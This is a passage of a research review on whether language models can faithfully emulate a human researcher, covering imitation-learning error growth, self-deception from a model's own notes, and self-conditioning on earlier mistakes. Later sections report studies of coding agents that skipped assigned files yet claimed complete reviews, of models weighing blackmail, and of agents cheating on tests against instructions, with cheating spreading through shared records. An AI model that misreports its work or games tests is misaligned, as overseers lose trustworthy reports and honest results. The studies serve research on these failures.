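Changing the loss does not help much if training still fits one step at a time. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any such method can end up with a squared distance of order H times the best available. The learner has to fix its approximation of each step before it takes later steps into account, so an early approximation that looked harmless may fit badly with what follows. They acknowledge a weakness in the theorem, which is that the best squared distance in their construction is 2 to the power of −H, or about one in a million for a run of 20 steps, so multiplying it by 20 does no practical damage. The coin example is better evidence of real harm, although it concerns only the logarithmic loss.

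In principle, the ρ-estimator avoids this growth. It compares candidate policies in pairs on whole runs and limits how much any one run can count for or against a candidate, so the hundred heads in a row could no longer outweigh the ordinary runs. The learner's squared distance is then at most a constant multiple of the best candidate's, whatever the horizon. But the method has to find the policy that does best against its strongest rival, and nobody knows how to do this efficiently for a large neural network.

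To find out whether any fast method could do as well, Rohatgi and colleagues studied a simple class of models that compute fixed features of the text so far and learn only how to weight them. Such a model resembles a language model with everything frozen except the last layer. They showed that no efficient algorithm can avoid the growth entirely in this class, assuming that a standard cryptographic problem is as hard as experts believe. The result did not rule out growth much slower than H.

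Jiang and colleagues have since filled most of the gap. For models of this class that choose between two tokens at each step, they give an efficient method whose squared distance is at most of order √H times the best. With ε² = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, that bound is about 0.03 instead of 1. They also prove that no efficient method returning a single model from the class can do better in general, assuming, as is widely believed, that the hardest problems in NP have no fast randomised algorithms. Language models are not currently trained this way, and nobody has shown that the method would work for them.

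Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, call the growth a "metric-induced artifact" of measuring with the Hellinger distance. They instead use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages log(P/Q) over the expert's runs and is what next-token training minimises. On this measure, the trained model is nearly as good as the best one at any length. H instead affects the error from limited data, which grows in proportion to H/n. Xu and colleagues consider this an improvement because more data can reduce that error.

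The mathematics on both sides is right, so the choice of measure depends on what the user wants. In the coin example, the divergence is about 0.69 for the setting of 0 and 0.44 for the setting of 1. It is lower for the setting that spoils 99 runs in 100 because it gives heavy weight to a rare run that neither setting can produce. The Hellinger distance is the better choice for someone who wants an ordinary run from an emulation to look like the original's work. An error proportional to H/n is also a problem for an emulation, which has to run for a long time from a small record.

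A bound without an explicit H may still depend on the length of the run. In *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) study training small models on larger ones. They point out that their guarantees contain constants that limit how far the two models' probabilities can differ over a whole run. If the limit applies to each step, the constant for the run can grow in proportion to H.

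### Misspecification in real language models

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested whether it matters that a language model can represent the expert it imitates. They improved small models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and used the improved versions as experts. Then they trained the original models, the students, on the experts' written solutions. The students matched their experts on arithmetic puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems, and practising with feedback from the expert brought no further improvement. When DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much larger model, wrote the solutions to one of those sets instead, the student fell well short of its expert.

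The tasks had checkable answers and needed only one response each, so the results are weak evidence about research that lasts for weeks. But they support the view that ordinary next-token training works well when the model is capable of matching the expert and much less well when it isn't. A human mathematician is surely harder for a language model to match than a larger language model is.

The same study explains how an expert the model cannot fully imitate can be a poor source of examples even for a single step. Suppose the original researcher usually proves results by a geometric insight that the model cannot reproduce, but in one paper out of 50 uses a longer calculation that it could. The model can learn to prove such results, but only from those few papers. In the worst case, the number of examples it needs is inversely proportional to how often the expert does something the model can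 copy.

A student can also get most of the answers right without being much like its expert, so good results on test problems are weak evidence of fidelity. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with a model about one eightieth of its size that had learned from it, using problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Their accuracy differed by only about 5 percentage points, but the distributions of their answer lengths differed by 30%, and the frequency of the word "wait" differed by 29 percentage points.

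### One researcher's record

In the experiments by Foster and colleagues, the imitator could represent its expert because the two networks had the same design. Nothing guarantees this for a person. Rohatgi and colleagues name two common sources of misspecification, limited capacity and missing information. Larger models reduce the first but not the second. (Missing information also causes a separate problem, in how a model interprets its own guesses.)

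An emulation's notes can cause misspecification. Rohatgi and colleagues give one example in which an expert's decisions depend on the full history of the run, but the model imitating the expert sees only the current state. An emulation that starts each session from a summary also lacks the full history. The mathematician in the colouring example would have remembered that she stopped at nine points, but a policy that reads only "theorem proved" cannot use that fact, however well it is trained.

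The theory also assumes that the recordings are of complete runs, made independently of one another and as long as the runs the learner will do. Published papers are not complete runs, so even a perfect imitator of them would only have learned to write papers. Full notebooks would be much better, but someone would still have to decide what counts as one run. If the whole career is one run, n is 1. Cutting it into a hundred projects gives n = 100, but the guarantee then covers only runs no longer than one project. If the chance of a departure within one project is at most 5%, the chance of a departure within twelve projects in a row is at most 60%, and there is no guarantee about what the emulation does after a departure. The projects are also not independent, since each builds on earlier ones and the researcher's interests change.

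A hundred runs are also very few. With R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound falls below 1 only if there are fewer than about 6,700 candidate policies. Adapting a language model to a person might involve a million adjustable 16-bit numbers, and with that many possible settings, getting the bound below 1 would take almost 90 million complete runs. The theorem therefore provides no assurance for an emulation trained on one career. This is no reason to expect the emulation to fail, because neural networks learn from far fewer examples than such counts suggest.

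The record also contains the researcher's slips, and many users would like an emulation that works as she would without them. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) model an expert who follows a good policy but takes a stray action with probability η at each step. A learner that has only the recordings can still come close to the expert as recorded, slips included. To match the good policy, it may need a number of recordings that grows roughly as (1 − η)^(−H), where H is the number of steps in a run, even if it knows how often slips happen and what they look like. This is because almost every long recording contains a slip, so the learner rarely sees a clean run. With one slip in a hundred steps, the number needed is multiplied by about 3 for runs of 100 steps and by about 23,000 for runs of 1,000.

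### Can other people's text make up for the shortage?

Pretraining a language model on a great deal of mathematics shortens the list of candidate policies in the bound before the model is given any of the original's papers. The model does not have to learn from her record that a proof by induction needs a base case or that a counterexample settles a question, and it can ignore the vast number of settings that no mathematician resembles. If pretraining left a thousand plausible candidates, the bound would be 0.85 after a hundred complete projects and 0.1 after about 850.

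The saving depends on the shorter list still including the researcher being emulated. If pretraining has left the model with a thousand types of mathematician and she fits none of them, the problem changes from a shortage of data to misspecification, and error grows as Rohatgi and colleagues describe. A researcher worth emulating is more likely than most to be missing from the list, because people want to emulate her for what she does differently.

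Pretraining probably helps correctness much more than fidelity. Where her record gives no guidance, the model falls back on what mathematicians usually do. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that giving models a researcher's papers did not bring their answers closer to the researcher's real text. An emulation deciding whether to keep looking for a network that needs five colours may well choose sensibly, but her papers and its pretraining give little reason to think it would choose as she would.

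## Why would an emulation believe what it wrote itself?

When a mathematician writes "the lemma holds" in her log, she has usually checked it, perhaps on scrap paper that nobody kept. A model trained on her logs learns that the pages after such a sentence treat the lemma as true. An emulation can write the same sentence without checking anything, because it is a likely next sentence. When it rereads the log, it takes the sentence as it would have taken hers and builds on the lemma. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this an auto-suggestive delusion: the model treats an action it merely sampled as evidence of something the imitated person knew. ("Believing" a lemma here only means giving high probability to text in which the lemma is true.)

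Unlike covariate shift, an auto-suggestive delusion can arise in a situation completely familiar from training. Ortega and colleagues point out that neither a more powerful model nor more recordings would remove it. The model has correctly learned how strongly a sentence counts as evidence when the original writes it, but the same sentence is weaker evidence when the emulation writes it.

### The prize and the frog

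In their simplest example, one box contains a prize and another a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model watches many rounds but sees only which box the expert opens and what is inside. It learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

Then the model has to act in the expert's place. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. In the rounds it learned from, the expert opened box 1 only when the prize was there, so the model predicts with certainty that box 1 holds the prize, although the real chance is one half.

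Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box opened. The model has applied Bayes' rule as if the expert had acted:

$$P(\theta=1\mid a=1)=\frac{1\times\frac12}{1\times\frac12+0\times\frac12}=1.$$

The 1 and the 0 are the expert's chances of opening box 1 when the prize is in box 1 and when it is in box 2. A model choosing at random opens box 1 half the time in either case, so both numbers should be one half:

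$$P(\theta=1\mid do(a=1))=\frac{\frac12\times\frac12}{\frac12\times\frac12+\frac12\times\frac12}=\frac12.$$

The first calculation conditions on the action, and the second treats it as an intervention. The do-operator, written do(a), marks an action as set without regard to the hidden facts that normally determine it. A falling barometer is evidence of coming rain, but not if someone turned the needle by hand.

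The model can still learn from the results of an intervention. If it opens box 1 and finds a frog, it can conclude that the prize is in box 2, but it can't learn anything from having chosen box 1.

The words a language model writes are actions, and the words it receives from a user or a program are observations. The model should use only the observations to infer what a knowledgeable author of the text so far must have known. Ordinary next-word prediction treats both kinds of words as evidence in the same way.

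### Five lemmas

Suppose that 60% of the lemmas the original considers are true. She writes "holds" for 95% of the true ones and for 5% of the false ones. Someone reading her log should then believe a lemma marked "holds" with probability

$$\frac{0.6\times0.95}{0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.05}=\frac{0.57}{0.59}\approx0.97.$$

An emulation that cannot tell true lemmas from false ones has still learned that she writes "holds" 59% of the time. It does the same, for true and false lemmas alike, so the right probability for a lemma it has marked "holds" is still 0.6. Having learned from her logs, it uses 0.97. (The truth of a lemma follows from its statement, so a predictor with unlimited computing power would not have to guess. For a real model, the truth can be as hidden as the prize.)

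The gap widens when a theorem rests on several lemmas. With "holds" written beside each of five independent lemmas, the emulation gives a probability of about 0.84 that all five are true, while the correct figure is about 0.08.

The delusion also makes the emulation reject true lemmas. It writes "fails" beside the remaining 41% of lemmas. A lemma has only a 7% chance of being true when the original writes "fails" beside it, so the emulation drops the lemmas it has marked this way. But 60% of them are true.

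A capable model often does some work on a lemma before writing about it. The table shows how much evidence a written "holds" gives that the lemma is true in different cases. The emulation always uses the figures in the first row.

| Who wrote "holds" | Written for true lemmas | Written for false lemmas | One lemma is true | All five are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original | 95% | 5% | 0.97 | 0.84 |
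| Emulation, no check | 59% | 59% | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Emulation, rough check | 80% | 40% | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Emulation, very good check | 99% | 1% | 0.99 | 0.97 |

So how far an emulation misjudges its own notes depends on the gap between its reliability and that of the original researcher. If it checks more carefully than she did, it will trust its notes slightly too little. If it guesses, it will trust them too much, and the problem is worse the more careful she was, because her care makes the notes convincing.

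This failure would also be hard to notice from outside. The emulation that does no checking writes "holds" and "fails" exactly as often as she would, so a reader couldn't tell the two logs apart without checking the lemmas. It would get a perfect score on a fidelity test that compared only the text. But 40% of the lemmas it marks "holds" are false, compared with about 3% of hers.

### Imitators that repeat themselves

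The same mistake can make an imitator persist in a bad choice despite evidence against it. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with a game that has one right lever out of five. After each pull, a signal indicates whether the lever was right, but in one setting the signal is wrong 30% of the time. The expert knows the right lever and pulls it 80% of the time, and each of the others 5%. The imitator sees all the pulls and signals but is never told which lever is right.

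Suppose the imitator pulls lever 3 at random and gets a bad signal. An expert would pull lever 3 80% of the time if it were the right lever, and 5% of the time if lever 1 were. If the imitator treats its own pull as the expert's, the pull therefore multiplies the odds in favour of lever 3 over lever 1 by 16. The bad signal divides those odds by only 2.3, because it has a 70% chance of appearing if lever 3 is wrong and a 30% chance if it is right. The odds in favour of lever 3 therefore rise about sevenfold after a failure, and they rise again after the next failure.

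In this setting, the imitator was no better than chance even after 2,000 pulls. A learner that ignored its own pulls and used only the signals did as well as the expert. Swamy and colleagues call the repetition "latching". They found that a small change in either error rate could decide whether the imitator latched or recovered. It recovered in more cases when the expert made more mistakes, since a pull by an unreliable expert is weaker evidence.

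They also trained simulated robots to run at a target speed that only the expert could see. In one version the imitators could tell whether they were running too fast or too slow, and in another they learned the target partway through. Behaviour cloning did worse when the imitator could also see its last five steps, even though those steps contained useful clues to the target. Robots trained with DAgger, in which the imitator learns from the expert's answers in situations it reaches itself, did not get sharply worse when given the same history.

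Research notes also contain the writer's past choices alongside results. If the original researcher spent two weeks on one family of networks, she probably had a reason to think it promising. An emulation that picked the family more or less at random could read two weeks of its own entries as a sign that it had such a reason, and keep working on a problem she would have left on the third day. This could happen even if all its results were correct.

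### Expecting a weaker successor

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates auto-suggestive delusions with a stock trader who knows whether a price is about to rise or fall. She buys before every rise and sells before every fall, so she always makes a profit. A model that sees only her trades and profits learns that every trade is profitable. When it trades in her place, it expects a profit each time but is wrong half the time.

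They also identify what they call predictor-policy incoherence, a related fault in which the model is mistaken about who will take the later steps. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses.

Suppose the model has learned from players who choose at random, and a user asks it to play as a winner would. Random players who start with a heart win half the time. Those who start with a diamond need two more diamonds, so they win only a quarter of the time. Two thirds of the winners in the data therefore started with a heart, and the model starts with a heart two thirds of the time. If it starts with a diamond, it always plays two more, because every winner who started that way did, yet it chooses its first card as if a random player would choose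 the next two.

An emulation could make this mistake when a user asks it for a successful proof and its training includes many mathematicians who would have failed. Some proofs require the author to get several hard steps right in a row, and most people who began one got stuck. The model may therefore choose a safer, weaker theorem even if it could have completed the harder proof. This problem doesn't arise if the user asks only for what the original would do next.

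### What retraining can remove

Both faults go away, at least in theory, if the model trains further on its own actions and their real outcomes. In its own games with the two boxes, the model finds a frog half the time. Retraining on those games would correct its auto-suggestive delusions by teaching it that its choice of box is no evidence of where the prize is.

For the card game, Douglas and colleagues consider a model that repeatedly retrains on its own winning games. At first, it has a one-third chance of starting with a diamond. Diamonds now win every time and hearts half the time, so each retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond. The chance rises to a half, then two thirds, then four fifths, and approaches one. They prove this works in general for games with a fixed number of rounds and a finite number of situations and moves, if the model initially gives every move some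 chance.

They tested the first fault with a small language-model-style network that learned to open a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five changed from game to game. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, so after training on their games, the network confidently predicted that the lock would open once it had set the last five switches. Retraining on its own attempts, with failures labelled as failures, taught the network to account for not having the code, which reduced the measured gap between its predictions and the true chances from 1.39 to 0.18. But the retraining didn't teach it the code, and its success rate hardly moved, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

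The test of the second fault used a Decision Transformer, a model that predicts moves given a desired result, trained on every possible game of tic-tac-toe. When the model was prompted to win and moved first against a random opponent, its score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of retraining on its own games, with a draw counted as half a win. The results only partly support the theory. Measured incoherence fell after the first round but rose after the second, although the proof guarantees a fall only in the long run.

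Retraining can correct an emulation's errors only if it uses real outcomes. If developers add the emulation's unchecked logs to its training data, the data will contain more pages where "holds" is followed by confident use of the lemma, and nothing that contradicts them. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining a model on such text only confirms its delusions. Rewarding successful results avoids this but can make the emulation work less like the original researcher.

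The paper's remedy is to keep the expert involved during training. The model acts, and its action stays in the record. The expert, who knows the hidden facts, then says what they would have done, and the model learns to predict that answer. Because the model chose its actions without knowing the hidden facts, those actions don't help predict the expert's answer, and the model learns not to treat them as evidence about those facts.

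This remedy isn't available if the original is dead. Once the model acts differently from the person in a recording, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Switching to a recording that contains the model's action doesn't help, because the hidden facts may have been different there. Even a record of every possible sequence of actions would not solve this. The developers would have to add assumptions about why the original acted as she did, and Ortega and colleagues left open how to build these into training.

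### Written checks and outside evidence

If the model in the first example can see where the prize is before it chooses, conditioning and intervening give the same answer. The same is true when a log contains a complete proof, because the reader can judge the lemma from the proof and the word "holds" underneath adds nothing. Delusions are therefore most likely where the log records conclusions without reasons, as summaries do. In the colouring example, if the original researcher herself had recorded the splitting theorem as proved, the entry might have meant that she had rechecked the argument the next morning.

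Outside evidence also helps, if there is enough of it. Suppose the emulation marks a lemma "holds" without checking and then runs two independent experiments. Each gives a result that is four times as likely if the lemma is false as if it is true. The correct probability that the lemma is true falls from 0.6 to about 0.09. The emulation's estimate starts at 0.97 and falls only to 0.64, so it still thinks the lemma is probably true. After three more such results, its estimate is below 0.03.

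The outside evidence also has to be real. A program's output is an observation, but the emulation's report of it may be just another sampled sentence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which coding agents skipped files they were assigned to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agent claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. An emulation that later read such a report would have no sign that files had been skipped. The same paper cites tests with faulty software tools, in which agents flagged an explicit error message 91% of the time but a plausible wrong value only 59%.

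In a very small case study, *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) rechecked ten claims by AI agents that they had fixed a piece of code. Four failed a mechanical check of whether the code named in the claim existed and was in use.

A model may even report a choice that it never made. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) considers a game in which the user asks a language model to choose a secret number and reply only "DONE". The model's internal state after that reply is the same in every game, so it cannot contain a different number each time. The model produces a number only when the user asks for it. Similarly, if an emulation writes "I found a pattern in the small cases" in its log without describing the pattern, the next session may supply one that no earlier session had found.

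### Tests on language models

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether models treat their own answers as evidence. They mainly used Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, which chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The model then answered the same question again, with its first answer either shown or hidden. Sometimes it also received advice that supposedly came from another model.

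Across all the kinds of advice, the model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden, even though the answer contained nothing the model couldn't work out again. With no advice, its confidence was almost exactly right when the answer was hidden and about 21 percentage points too high when it was visible.

This looks like an auto-suggestive delusion, but in a further experiment, Kumaran and colleagues attributed the visible answer to a different model and the effect disappeared. Another model's answer is real evidence and should have counted for more than the model's own earlier answer, but it counted for less. They conclude that the model tends to stay consistent with itself, whereas in Ortega's account the model treats its own words as an informed person's. Either cause would lead an emulation to trust its notes too much. The experiment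 also suggests that this trust depends on whom the notes name as their author.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake either in a user's message or in the model's own reply. Fourteen models without special training in reasoning reached the right answer on average 64.5% less often when the mistake was in their own reply. They often had the knowledge to correct it, since they did so when it came from the user. Adding "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the difference.

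Tsui traces this to training data. In most ordinary collections of example answers, the typical answer contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while those written by reasoning models are full of them. Reasoning models, which now do most long tasks, showed little or no such difference, and some did slightly better on their own mistakes. Training a reasoning model further on one person's finished papers, which contain almost no visible corrections, could remove part of this benefit, but nobody appears to have tested that.

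The size of the effect is also uncertain, because Tsui planted the mistakes. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the mistakes they had actually made and left uncorrected when those mistakes were moved into a user's message. They may not have known enough to catch most of the rest.

Experiments that use planted text can also underestimate how much a model trusts its own words. *Thought Branches* (2025) changed sentences in models' written reasoning about whether to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Sentences written by a person or another model had little effect, and the models often ignored them. Replacement sentences that the model itself had generated at the same point changed its decisions much more, and in some cases stopped the blackmail entirely. An emulation's notes also consist of sentences that the model generated itself.

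## What happens in experiments when models read their own earlier output?

Language models make mistakes more often when the text they are continuing already contains their own mistakes, an effect called self-conditioning. In the experiment that introduced the term, models that reason before answering did not show the effect, but in later experiments wrong text misled reasoning models too. These experiments all used general-purpose models on tasks such as arithmetic, coding and online shopping, so they apply to an emulated researcher only by analogy.

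### A running sum with planted mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tests models on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 five-letter words. At every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. In the first tests, the models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

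The team tested seven open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. The models were almost perfect at just looking up numbers or just adding two of them, but they struggled to do both while keeping a running total.

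Longer runs contain more mistakes even at a constant error rate, as in the p^t formula, but here the error rate rose as the run went on. The researchers scored a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so errors carried over from earlier totals do not explain the rise.

As a run goes on, the history gets longer and contains more mistakes, and either could cause accuracy to fall. To separate the two effects, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, chose what share of these would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when the history had no mistakes, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of mistakes rose, with the number of turns unchanged.

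Larger models were more accurate over long tasks, but they were no better at handling mistakes in their history. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and the largest Qwen3 model were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a clean history, but all three got worse as the number of planted mistakes increased. The researchers suggest a link with the way models learn a task from examples in the prompt. Larger models are better at continuing a pattern, which could include a list of wrong totals.

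The effect of self-conditioning on a long run depends on whether the error rate rises with the number of earlier mistakes or with their share of the steps. Suppose the chance of an error starts at 0.001 per step and nobody corrects anything. Without self-conditioning, a run of 500 steps contains 0.5 errors on average and a run of 1,000 contains one. If each error in the notes adds 0.003 to the error rate at every later step, the averages are about 1.2 and 6.3, so doubling the length multiplies the errors by more than five. If the error rate instead rises by half the share of earlier steps that were wrong, the averages are about 1 and 2, so errors still grow linearly with length. The running-sum experiment can't distinguish these cases, because at turn 100 a larger share of mistakes is also a larger number.

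### Why reasoning helped

With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models no longer showed the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every answer in the history was wrong.

The researchers offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at the task, which may make it less likely to continue whatever text it is given. The history also left out the model's reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may have reasoned about each turn afresh. In the reasoning the team inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

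Gemma 3 models still showed self-conditioning when asked to think step by step. They lacked Qwen3's training in reasoning and also had their reasoning from earlier turns in context, so this result doesn't show which explanation is right.

The team also tried simpler remedies, such as asking models to recheck their previous total before each answer. Rechecking helped Gemma 3 at first, but it filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking. These results fit earlier research, summarised in *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), which found that models struggle to correct themselves without outside help but can often fix a mistake once told where it is.

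Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when it could see only its most recent turns, and the fewer turns it saw, the better it did. This works because the last total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. But a model that sees only the last total cannot detect an error in it. Taking a majority vote among several answers at each turn helped only slightly, even with as much computation as step-by-step reasoning.

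Reasoning also let models do much more in a single reply. In 2025, GPT-5 could add up the numbers for 2,176 words at once with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without reasoning, even the largest models tested managed no more than six.

The researchers looked for self-conditioning in more realistic work by reviewing records of failed runs by AI agents. They estimate that something similar happened in 48% of failures on household tasks in a text-based world, 33% in online shopping and 20% on general research questions. One shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results until it failed. The researchers made these judgements by hand, and an agent may repeat a mistake because the task is too hard for it, regardless of what is in its history.

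### A wrong count that persists

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) measured separately several abilities that a long run requires. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, received 400 records one at a time. For each record it had to write how many records it had received so far, add two numbers, and flag the record if its code had appeared before. The model's answers stayed in the context. Serval ran this 20 times.

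The model never got the count wrong, and its additions were about as good late in the run as early on. But it made mistakes about repeated codes roughly six times as often after step 200. It missed some repeats after a gap of 150 or 300 steps. It also flagged new codes as repeats, once in 3,860 new codes before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 after it. An emulation with this weakness might redo an experiment from weeks ago, or skip a new one because it thinks it has already tried it. The rise also appeared when Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind. This suggests that self-conditioning was not the only cause, although it left just five late errors to count on each of two computers.

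When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs, but its additions hardly changed. A list of the codes seen so far reduced mistakes about repeats but also made the model lose count in every run, so notes that help with one part of a task can harm another.

Serval then changed one of the model's answers so that the count was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the count was still ten too high about 20 steps later. When the prompt included the correct count at every later step, the model recovered in all 20 runs, usually at once. A single reminder was much less reliable. In a version with irrelevant text before each record, 15 runs received one reminder after their first counting error. Only four then stayed correct to the end, and five never recovered.

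The rules required the model to carry its previous count forward, so it was partly following instructions. It also had no reason to treat the count as wrong, just as the emulation in the colouring example had no reason to doubt a theorem that its summary listed as proved. The running-sum experiment's scoring would mark every count after the planted mistake as correct, because the model did add one each time. That experiment measured how often old mistakes lead to new ones, but a false lemma can ruin a project without causing any new mistake in later reasoning.

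### Reasoning models with a wrong solution in view

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems along with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing a new one. Across four sets of competition mathematics problems, one wrong solution lowered the average accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, from 51% to 18%. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86% to 83% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 96% to 94%. The four sets contained only 60 problems in total, so the smaller drops may partly be chance.

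Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. Some recovered when they worked out for themselves that it was wrong, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than with no solution in view. To measure how similar attempts were in structure, Cheng and colleagues also used a puzzle in which players combine four numbers to make 24. New attempts were closer to the wrong one than attempts from scratch were. An approach that the original researcher would never have tried could therefore keep influencing an emulation even after the emulation has rejected it.

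Accuracy fell further as the number of wrong solutions grew, even when the prompt contained no correct ones. This suggests that the number of mistakes matters as well as their share, so errors in a long run could grow faster than linearly. *Pigeonholing* (2026) also reports worse results after more turns of mistakes. On multiple-choice science questions, more than 75% of the wrong answers from seven open models repeated a mistake already in the context. A model's performance without those mistakes in its context did not strongly predict how much they affected it.

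This seems to conflict with the running-sum experiment, where reasoning models did equally well whatever their earlier answers were. The results may differ because a wrong solution contains a method and plausible-looking steps, while a wrong total is only a number. The models in the running-sum experiment could also work out a new total without using the earlier ones.

Long notes may also make reasoning models less careful. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), two models reasoned more briefly and checked their work less often when the prompt contained a lot of other text. Adding a sentence about checking everything again recovered part of the lost accuracy, and recovered more when the researchers also removed the extra text.

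### Conversations that start badly

A model can also go wrong by answering too early and then sticking to that answer. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same tasks either in one message or in pieces over several turns. In one example, the user asks how long Jay will need to make 60 snowballs and says he can make 20 an hour. The user adds only in the last message that two melt every 15 minutes, so a model that has already answered "three hours" has to change its answer to five.

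Models scored 39% lower on average when the information came in pieces. Their best runs were only 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models guessed at missing details, offered complete solutions too soon and then relied too heavily on those solutions. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. Their longer replies tended to contain more assumptions, which the models could later confuse with what the user had asked for.

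Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, disagree about the cause, arguing that models misunderstand what users intend and that this is a communication failure, not a lack of ability. This may well explain the bad early guesses. But Laban and colleagues also tried repeating all the information in a final message. GPT-4o then scored 77%, compared with 91% when it received the same pieces in a single message at the start. It had all the information in both cases, so the earlier turns were probably still lowering its score after the user's intention had become clear.

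In ordinary conversations, models often don't need the full text of their earlier replies. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took real conversations and replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary. GPT-5 judged that four models, including GPT-5.2, often answered the next message at least as well as with the full history. With the full history, the models sometimes repeated old errors or habits of style. For instance, one model wrote code for one method of plotting data, then carried a setting over to a different method, where it caused a bug. But more than a third of the users' messages made sense without any history, which is rarely true of an entry in a research log.

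### Agents that learn from their own past runs

Some agents store records of completed tasks and use the most similar ones as examples for the next task. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three such agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, a small model. One answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path and one identified network attacks. The more similar a new task was to a stored one, the more closely the agent's output followed the stored output, including any mistakes.

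The team compared four ways of deciding what to store. The table shows each agent's success rate.

| What the agent adds to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (fixed starting examples) | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that an AI judge approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that match the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

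Storing every run was worse than storing nothing. Having an AI judge select which runs to store helped a lot with health records, but made the driving agent perform worse than if it had never added to its memory. The best method needs the right answer to every task, which an emulation doing new mathematics does not have.

Xiong and colleagues also measured how errors accumulated. They gave a second driving agent the same examples, but with correct outputs in place of the first agent's own. The first agent fell steadily further behind when it stored every run or relied on the AI judge to choose which to store, but it caught up when it stored only runs that matched the known answer. This is unusually direct evidence that errors compound through an agent's own records and that good selection can prevent it.

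Agents can also store general rules that they infer from their runs. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that deleting a faulty rule may not get rid of it, because the agent may infer it again from runs in memory that followed it. They compared agents that stored their rules for reuse with agents that discarded the rules after each task and worked out new ones from the records. On household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 26.7% of the time when it kept its rules and 54.7% when it discarded them. The gap was much smaller for a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-Next (92.7% against 96.0%). The evidence that faulty rules reappear is weaker, since it consists of associations between earlier and later rules.

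### Records that change conduct

An agent that reads about a rule being broken may break it too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. Correct code failed that test, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognised the test. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified.

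Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code that showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each piece. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

The most relevant comparison for an emulation is between records that attributed a cheat to the agent itself and records that attributed it to a teammate. When the record presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated, and when it presented the same cheat as a teammate's, all 84 did. The label also mattered in Kumaran and colleagues' test of factual questions, but in the opposite direction, with models sticking to a visible answer only if it was labelled as their own.

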